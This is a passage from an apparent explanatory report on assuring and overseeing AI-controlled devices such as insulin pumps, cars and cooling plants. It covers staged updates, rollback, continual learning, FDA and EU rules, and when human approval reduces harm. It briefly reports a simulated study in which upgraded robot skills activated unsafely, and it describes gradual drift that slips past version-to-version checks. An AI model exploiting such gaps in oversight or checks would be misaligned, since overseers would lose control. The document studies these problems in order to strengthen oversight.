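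Test cases also lose value with repeated use. If a team tries 20 unfit models and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Keeping some cases for a single final test reduces this problem, but the maker then needs new cases for the next update.

Next, the maker can run the new predictor alongside the old one on pumps in use without letting it control doses, like the shadow mode proposed for cooling plants. The comparison becomes less informative once the two versions disagree. If the new version would have given half a unit more insulin at noon, its one o'clock calculations still start from the glucose level and active insulin that followed the old version's dose. Running two networks also takes processor time, and engineers must make sure this does not delay the dose limit.

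A staged release then gives control to the new version on a few pumps at a time. A thousand pumps run for a total of 168,000 hours in a week. A dangerous fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would cause about 17 failures in that week, compared with about 1,680 if the maker had updated all 100,000 pumps at once. A week without failures rules out only rates above about one in 56,000 hours, so the next group should be larger but still limited. The maker should choose the pumps at random, because people who volunteer for early updates may manage their diabetes unusually well. A staged release in winter can still miss a fault that appears in hot weather.

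Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested such a sequence on a simulated robot arm. Before activating a new version of a skill, their system checked whether other software could still call it, whether existing safety rules still constrained it, whether its behaviour had worsened and whether recovery still worked. Over six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds, immediate replacement gave a task success rate of 72.9 per cent, but the rate of unsafe activations rose to 60 per cent by the last round. The staged process had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4 per cent. Silent running exposed 40 per cent of the upgrade faults that isolated tests had missed.

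The experiment supports using several stages, since each caught faults that others did not. Its figures are weak evidence about real devices, because the researchers designed both the faulty upgrades and the checks. No unsafe activations occurred in 90 rounds, but even if the rounds were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent.

### Rollback

Qin and colleagues found that rollback, or returning to the previous version, succeeded in 79.8 per cent of cases in which a skill deteriorated after activation. A safety case should therefore not assume that rollback always works.

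Rolling back an update is harder in an insulin pump than on a web server, because restoring the old software does not return the patient's body to its earlier state. Insulin delivered by the new version is still active, and the old version has to account for it. If the update changed how the pump stores its dosing history, the old version may read the active insulin as zero and deliver too much. Engineers can test for this by switching versions at difficult moments, such as ten minutes after a large dose. They also have to decide what to do when the old version has a security flaw that the update fixed, since an attacker could try to force the pump back to it. The safest choice may then be a simple fallback controller that updates never replace.

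### Devices that keep learning

Some devices learn while they are in use. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested retrained every day, and Kovatchev hopes that future pumps will adapt to their wearers. If 100,000 pumps each learned separately, they would contain 100,000 different predictors after a few months. Results from one pump would be weaker evidence about the others, but a flaw would be less likely to affect the whole fleet at once.

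Restricting what a device can learn makes it easier to assure. An insulin pump could adjust only its estimate of how strongly insulin affects the wearer, within 20 per cent of the value their clinician set. Engineers could then prove that the dose limit is safe throughout that range. Alternatively, the pump could train a new predictor in the background and activate it only after it passes fixed tests.

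Those tests need to compare each new version with the one that the regulator originally approved. If each week's predictor were compared only with the last and could request up to 2 per cent more insulin, every step would look harmless, but after 26 weeks the pump could request 67 per cent more. A faulty sensor could cause such a drift if its readings trained the predictor to overestimate how much insulin the wearer needs.

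### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the FDA. That would be slow for software that its maker retrains several times a year. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

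The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For the pump, a plan might let the maker retrain the predictor every quarter with the same inputs. The maker could release the new model only if, in every scenario group, its errors at low glucose were no worse than those of the originally authorised version. The plan would not let the maker extend the pump to young children or replace the hand-written cut-off with the predictor.

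Under this arrangement, the regulator judges the test that the model must pass instead of the finished model. This works well if the test is good, but if the test omits long exercise, the maker can follow the plan exactly and still release a pump that works worse for runners. The plan therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as a single update would.

### The EU Machinery Regulation and the 2026 omnibus

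European Union rules for industrial machines address self-learning more directly. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products such as industrial robots and presses. Insulin pumps come under separate medical-device rules.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The Regulation also forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A self-evolving control system must not act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Manufacturers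 must enable a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload and keep data on that software's safety decisions for one year.

The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term most naturally describes a component that keeps learning in use. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a model with fixed parameters may also qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification services, and its reading is not official. If that reading is right, almost any neural network in a safety component would need an independent assessment.

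The Regulation treats planned updates more leniently than unplanned ones. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it increases the danger enough to require new guards, protective devices or structural measures. Whoever makes such a modification can become legally responsible as the manufacturer. A retrained model could therefore make a machine more dangerous without counting as a substantial modification, although the manufacturer would still have to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements.

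AI safety components in machines were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the AI omnibus, removed most of this overlap. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until these apply, makers may have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's existing provisions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that studies occupational risks, notes that harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. Assessors will therefore have to judge early products without an agreed technical benchmark, unless standards written for the AI Act are ready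 in time.

Medical devices stay under the AI Act. Its requirements for high-risk AI in these devices, including human oversight, apply from 2 August 2028. Models already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares makers from recertifying old products, but it could discourage a pump maker from releasing a safer predictor if the change would end the exemption.

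### Confirmation bias and weak assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a pump is safe will look for tests it passes. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

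The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently completed it when a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the main fire danger and left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified".

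A large safety case can also make weak assumptions hard to see. If each of the four claims in the pump's case has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80 per cent. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole case and showed that they can give implausible results. A single confidence figure for the whole case is therefore less useful than a list of the assumptions that would do the most damage if they were false.

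Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on software assurance, recommend writing counter-arguments, or "defeaters", into the safety case. Next to the claim about the dose limit, the pump maker would write "unless the sensor reads too high" and then either answer the objection or mark it as unresolved. Some psychological evidence supports this approach. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues asked students to assess studies of the death penalty. They told some students simply to be fair, and others to consider how they would have judged each study if its results had pointed the other way. The second group was less biased. It is unclear how well this applies to engineers with a product deadline, but the method takes little effort.

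Independent reviewers can find mistakes that the authors overlook. As printed, one requirement in the case by Bagheri and colleagues has the controller give additional insulin while glucose is below its target. A safe pump should do the opposite, and the error is probably a slip in the wording. A programmer might implement it, but a clinician would notice it quickly. Independence helps only if the reviewer examines the work, however. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, had approved BAE's work without reading the reports.

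Evidence from use can show that a claim in the safety case is false, even if everyone who worked on the case believed it. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that, if crossed, shows a particular claim to be false. To test the claim that users take over within 30 minutes, the pump maker could record every alarm and reopen the case if more than 5 per cent of night alarms went unanswered for that long. The maker has to set the threshold before the data come in, because otherwise it can find an excuse for each bad month.

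Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis system for which monitoring after deployment revealed hazards the designers had missed. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, which led the team to reconsider its original hazard analysis. Uber could have used an indicator in the same way before the Tempe crash. A count of how often its operators met people crossing away from crosswalks would have contradicted its software's assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks.

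## Deciding how much authority a person should keep

One claim in the pump's safety case depends on the user taking over within 30 minutes of an alarm. The maker could give her more to do, for instance by requiring her approval before every dose, or less, by never requiring it. Extra checks do not necessarily make the pump safer, because each one takes time and gives her a chance to make a mistake.

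### When a human check reduces harm

The earlier formula for the combined accuracy of a person and a machine counted every error equally. A fairer comparison weights each error by its harm. As before, e is the probability that the device's action is wrong, c is the share of wrong actions that the person corrects, and s is the share of right actions that she spoils. Here a correction counts only if it comes in time. Four more quantities measure harm:

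- H is the harm from a wrong action that nobody corrects.
- W is the harm from a right action that the person blocks or changes for the worse.
- D is the average harm from waiting for her answer.
- A is the harm each request does by using up attention that she needs elsewhere, as when a user who has answered ten prompts ignores a real alarm.

A check reduces the expected harm per action only if

ecH > (1 − e)sW + D + A.

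The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the harm the check adds. If she cannot answer before the deadline, c is zero and the check can only add harm.

Wrong overrides can do great damage. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and an indirect reading suggested there was too much water. The operators therefore shut off pumps that the safety system had started, and over a third of the core melted.

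The value of c also depends on how often a person has to respond to the device. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, frequently stopped with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, argues in a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times that operators restarted it so many times a day that their confirmation became meaningless. One operator restarted it repeatedly during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave the patient several overdoses.

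### A slow decision and a fast one

Suppose an insulin pump's software proposes new background rates once a week, and the user or her clinician has a day to check them. The figures below are invented. They measure harm in hours of glucose outside the target range, with many extra hours added for a dangerous low.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong (e) | 5% |
| Wrong proposals corrected (c) | 60% |
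| Right proposals spoiled (s) | 10% |
| Harm from a wrong proposal (H) | 100 hours |
| Harm from spoiling a right one (W) | 10 hours |
| Harm from the delay (D) | 1 hour |
| Harm from lost attention (A) | 0.1 hours |

The check prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 hours of harm per proposal. It causes 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.05 hours, so it is worth having.

If the software improves until fewer than about 3.4 per cent of its proposals are wrong, the same check does more harm than good. At 1 per cent, it prevents 0.6 hours and causes about 2.1. People may also look less carefully when errors are rare, which would lower c.

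The maker can still keep the check for the changes that cause the most harm. Suppose 10 per cent of the proposals are large changes, and these account for 80 per cent of the harm. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected harm is 8 hours for each large change and 0.2 hours for each small one. Checking a large change prevents 4.8 hours of harm, still well above the roughly 2.1 hours lost by checking, while checking a small one prevents only 0.13 hours. The pump should therefore request approval for large changes and make small ones by itself.

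Emergency braking leaves too little time for this. A car travelling at 20 metres per second detects an obstacle 60 metres ahead. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds. If the driver had to approve the braking and took 2.7 seconds, the average take-over time in the driving experiments, the car would start braking 6 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 17 metres per second. With the spread of response times assumed earlier, only about one driver in five would respond in time.

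Requiring the driver's approval would prevent some needless braking but would cause far more harm by delaying necessary braking. Suppose one braking command in ten is false, a needless stop causes 1 unit of harm, and a collision causes 50. Even if the driver blocked every false command, the check would prevent only 0.1 units of harm per command, while late braking would cause about 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 36 units. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024, and these systems brake without the driver's approval.

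People still have authority over an automatic braking system, because engineers choose in advance how certain the software must be to brake and can examine each activation afterwards.

The inequality compares average harm, so it treats one severe injury as equal to many small inconveniences that add up to the same harm. A maker who wants to give deaths extra weight can raise H for actions that could kill, which favours keeping a check on those actions if there is time for one.

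### Staffing for a fleet

When remote staff do the checking, D also depends on how many other devices are asking. Suppose 1,000 devices each make a request every two hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. The average number of people busy is

1,000 × 1/120 ≈ 8.3.

A company with exactly eight people on duty would fall further behind every hour. With nine, a device would wait a little over a minute on average, and with 12 it would wait about three seconds. These waiting times, like the fan-out estimates, assume that requests are independent and vary in length.

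If a power failure increases requests twentyfold, about 167 people are needed. The monthly average barely reflects this peak, because one such hour a month raises it only from 8.3 to about 8.6 people.

During the surge, the 12 people on duty answer 12 requests a minute. After each answer, a device runs for about six minutes before it sends another request, so only about 70 of the 1,000 devices are running at any moment. More than 900 are waiting, each for over an hour. Waymo's robotaxis had this kind of backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

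Keeping 167 people on duty permanently would solve the problem on paper, but about 95 per cent of them would normally have nothing to do, and idle supervisors lose attention and practice. It is more useful to ask how long each device can safely wait. If n devices need help at the same moment, each request takes time h, and every device can wait for time T, the company needs about

nh/T people.

Answering 1,000 hospital pumps that have suspended insulin and can wait an hour takes about 17 people. Answering 1,000 cars stopped in traffic lanes within two minutes takes 500, and even two minutes may be too long. If the cars can first park themselves somewhere safe and wait an hour, 17 people are enough. Engineers can therefore reduce the number of staff needed by making the safe state last longer. Staff can also answer the most urgent requests first, provided each request includes how long the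 device can wait.

### Between full approval and full autonomy

Designers can give people some authority without asking them to approve everything.

| Design | The person's role | Hazards it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of irreversible actions only | Confirms a few major actions | Severe, lasting harm, where waiting is safe | Works only if requests are rare |
| Limits enforced by the device | Sets the limits in advance | Fast or frequent actions with a measurable danger | A limit may not fit a new situation |
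| Veto window | Can cancel an announced action before it starts | Delay is also harmful, and someone is usually available | An absent person lets errors through |
| Action followed by review | Examines the records later | Small, reversible effects that build up slowly | Cannot prevent the first harm |
| Local fallback | None at the time | The deadline is too short or the connection may fail | The fallback may be wrong for the situation |

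"Irreversible" needs a practical definition. Every dose of insulin is irreversible, but asking the user to approve all 288 small adjustments a day would lead her to approve them by habit, as Therac-25 operators learned to dismiss frequent error messages. The pump could ask only about doses above two units, which might mean four requests a day, mostly at meals, when the user is awake and knows what she will eat.

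Setting limits in advance lets people use their judgement when they have time to think. A clinician can spend ten minutes choosing a maximum amount of active insulin, and the pump can then enforce it in every cycle, including at night. The limit reflects what the clinician knew that day, so someone has to revise it if the patient becomes ill or loses weight. The limit also offers less protection if a user frustrated by high glucose can raise it with one tap.

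The difference between approval and a veto is what happens when nobody answers. With approval, the device does nothing. With a veto, it goes ahead. If B is the benefit of a right action, doing nothing is the better response to silence only if

eH > (1 − e)B.

If 1 per cent of actions are wrong, a device should wait for a person's approval when a wrong action would do more than 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. Restarting a press while a worker may be reaching into it meets that condition easily, so the press should wait for approval. Lowering the water temperature in a cooling plant before a hot afternoon probably does not, so giving a person 15 minutes to veto the change would be more suitable.

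Review afterwards also suits the cooling plant. If it changes its settings every five minutes, it makes about 2,000 changes a week, too many for an engineer to judge each one in advance. If she instead examined a random sample of 60 and found no bad decisions, she could use the rule of three to estimate that fewer than about 5 per cent of all the decisions were bad. Reviewing a pump's doses in the same way could reveal that they are regularly too large after exercise, but only after the user had received them.

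Local fallback controllers are essential for anything that cannot wait, but the designer still has to check that the fallback is safe in the device's current state, as the Cruise crash showed.

These designs can work together. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose a sequence of safeguards for AI systems that run operations such as supply chains. When a measurement crosses a hard limit, the system narrows the range of actions it may take. If the breaches persist, it switches to a more cautious policy. If the risk stays high, a person must authorise each further commitment. They recommend setting the thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms and delay against the reviewers' workload.

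The order is sensible because the automatic steps are fast and the human step is slow. But the last step suits a warehouse better than a pump. At night the pump might wait hours for authorisation, so the cautious policy has to be safe for that long. Dai and colleagues present a conceptual framework and do not test the sequence on real devices.

### What the guidance and laws require

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, issued voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical processes such as water treatment and traffic signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It also recommends that every process that uses AI be able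 to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

CISA and its partner agencies distinguish AI that only makes recommendations from AI that directly influences control. Engineers can put recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. Active control needs more caution, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. For active control, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. They also advise operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails, and to negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

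The guidance does not ban AI control without human approval. A person could not approve each correction by a motor controller that corrects itself hundreds of times a second, but the controller's owner could still follow the advice on thresholds and fallback.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding but does not yet apply. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

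Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A pump with enforced limits, clear alarms and a stop button could plausibly comply. Each stop would need a time limit, since a pump can safely stay off only for a while. Overriding a dose helps only before the pump delivers it.

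The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness alone may not help much, since some drivers in the Volvo experiments hit the obstacle despite their training on the car's limits.

The AI omnibus of July 2026 postponed these duties. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as insulin pumps. A new clause, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 and other requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to adopt the details, so pump makers do not yet know exactly which oversight rules they will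 have to meet.

Cars have their own rules, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to the group of products they belong to. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up copy of the proposed amendments, does not list Article 14 among them.

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply, covers cars that keep their lane while the driver does something else. The car must prompt the driver early enough for her to take over. If she does not respond, it begins a manoeuvre to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. With the response times assumed earlier, about one driver in 2,000 would need longer than that. When a collision is imminent, the car must act by itself.

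Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, while an authorised car is driving itself, the company behind the system is responsible for the way it drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for that driving, but must still respond to a request to take over. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

From July 2026, a 2024 California law requires operators of driverless cars to direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of a message from the emergency services. Sending one instruction to the whole fleet avoids the queue that would form if staff had to redirect each car separately.

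### The case for required oversight and the case against it

CISA and its partners argue that operators can make better decisions because they know the context, as the pump user does when she is about to go for a run. They add that people can catch errors and anomalies in the AI's behaviour, and that regular involvement keeps them in practice for emergencies. They also hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, a responsibility that is harder to exercise if nobody has the power to intervene.

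The agencies also expect human involvement to increase trust in the system. That is a weaker argument for safety, since the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle had reported more trust in the car than those who avoided it. The agencies acknowledge some of the problems with oversight, including lost skills and operators overloaded by false alarms, but their guidance gives no figures for how often operators catch an AI system's mistakes.

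Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the overseeing the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, an agency that can point to a human overseer can justify using a faulty algorithm without fixing it, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could adopt the system. He writes about decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, not machines that must act within seconds. The first flaw could be more serious in fast devices, where people have less time to think. It could be less serious in some slow ones, because a pump user sees the effect of a wrong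 setting within hours, while an official may never learn that a decision was wrong.

Elish, an anthropologist, compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. After an accident, the nearest person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over and protecting the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed human error, although poor control-room design had given the operators misleading information.

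Certification can have the same effect. According to Elish, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. UN Regulation No. 157 avoids some of this problem by requiring the car to stop if the driver does not respond.

The Tempe crash partly fits her account. Shortly after it, the local police chief told a reporter that his preliminary view was that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors later found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the operator had been streaming a television show, so she was not simply a scapegoat. If the outcome was unfair, it was because so little of the formal blame fell on the company, which had removed the second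 crew member and had not watched the operator's recordings.

Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they do not show how often blame is misplaced. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 accidents, in which press reports blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became widely known. She does not oppose automation, and credits it with making air travel much safer.

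These criticisms are good reasons to require evidence before counting a person as a safeguard, but they do not show that devices would be safer with nobody watching. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death in Tempe. Green's institutional review takes place before a system goes into use, so it could not stop a device in use from giving a wrong dose.

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. The agencies recommend keeping a person involved in critical decisions by default, whereas Green would require evidence that this person can do the job. A pump maker could provide that evidence by measuring c, as it would test any other component. To claim that users miss fewer than one night alarm in ten, it would need about 30 unannounced test alarms without a miss. It would have to spread these tests across many users and repeat them after the users had owned the pump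 for a year or more.

The maker could also apply Elish's argument before anything goes wrong, by checking for each hazard whether the user would have the information, time and controls to prevent harm. She would lack the information if a faulty sensor gave both her and the pump a false reading, so the maker should not rely on her to catch that hazard in the safety case. She can still have a stop button in case she notices a problem the maker did not foresee.
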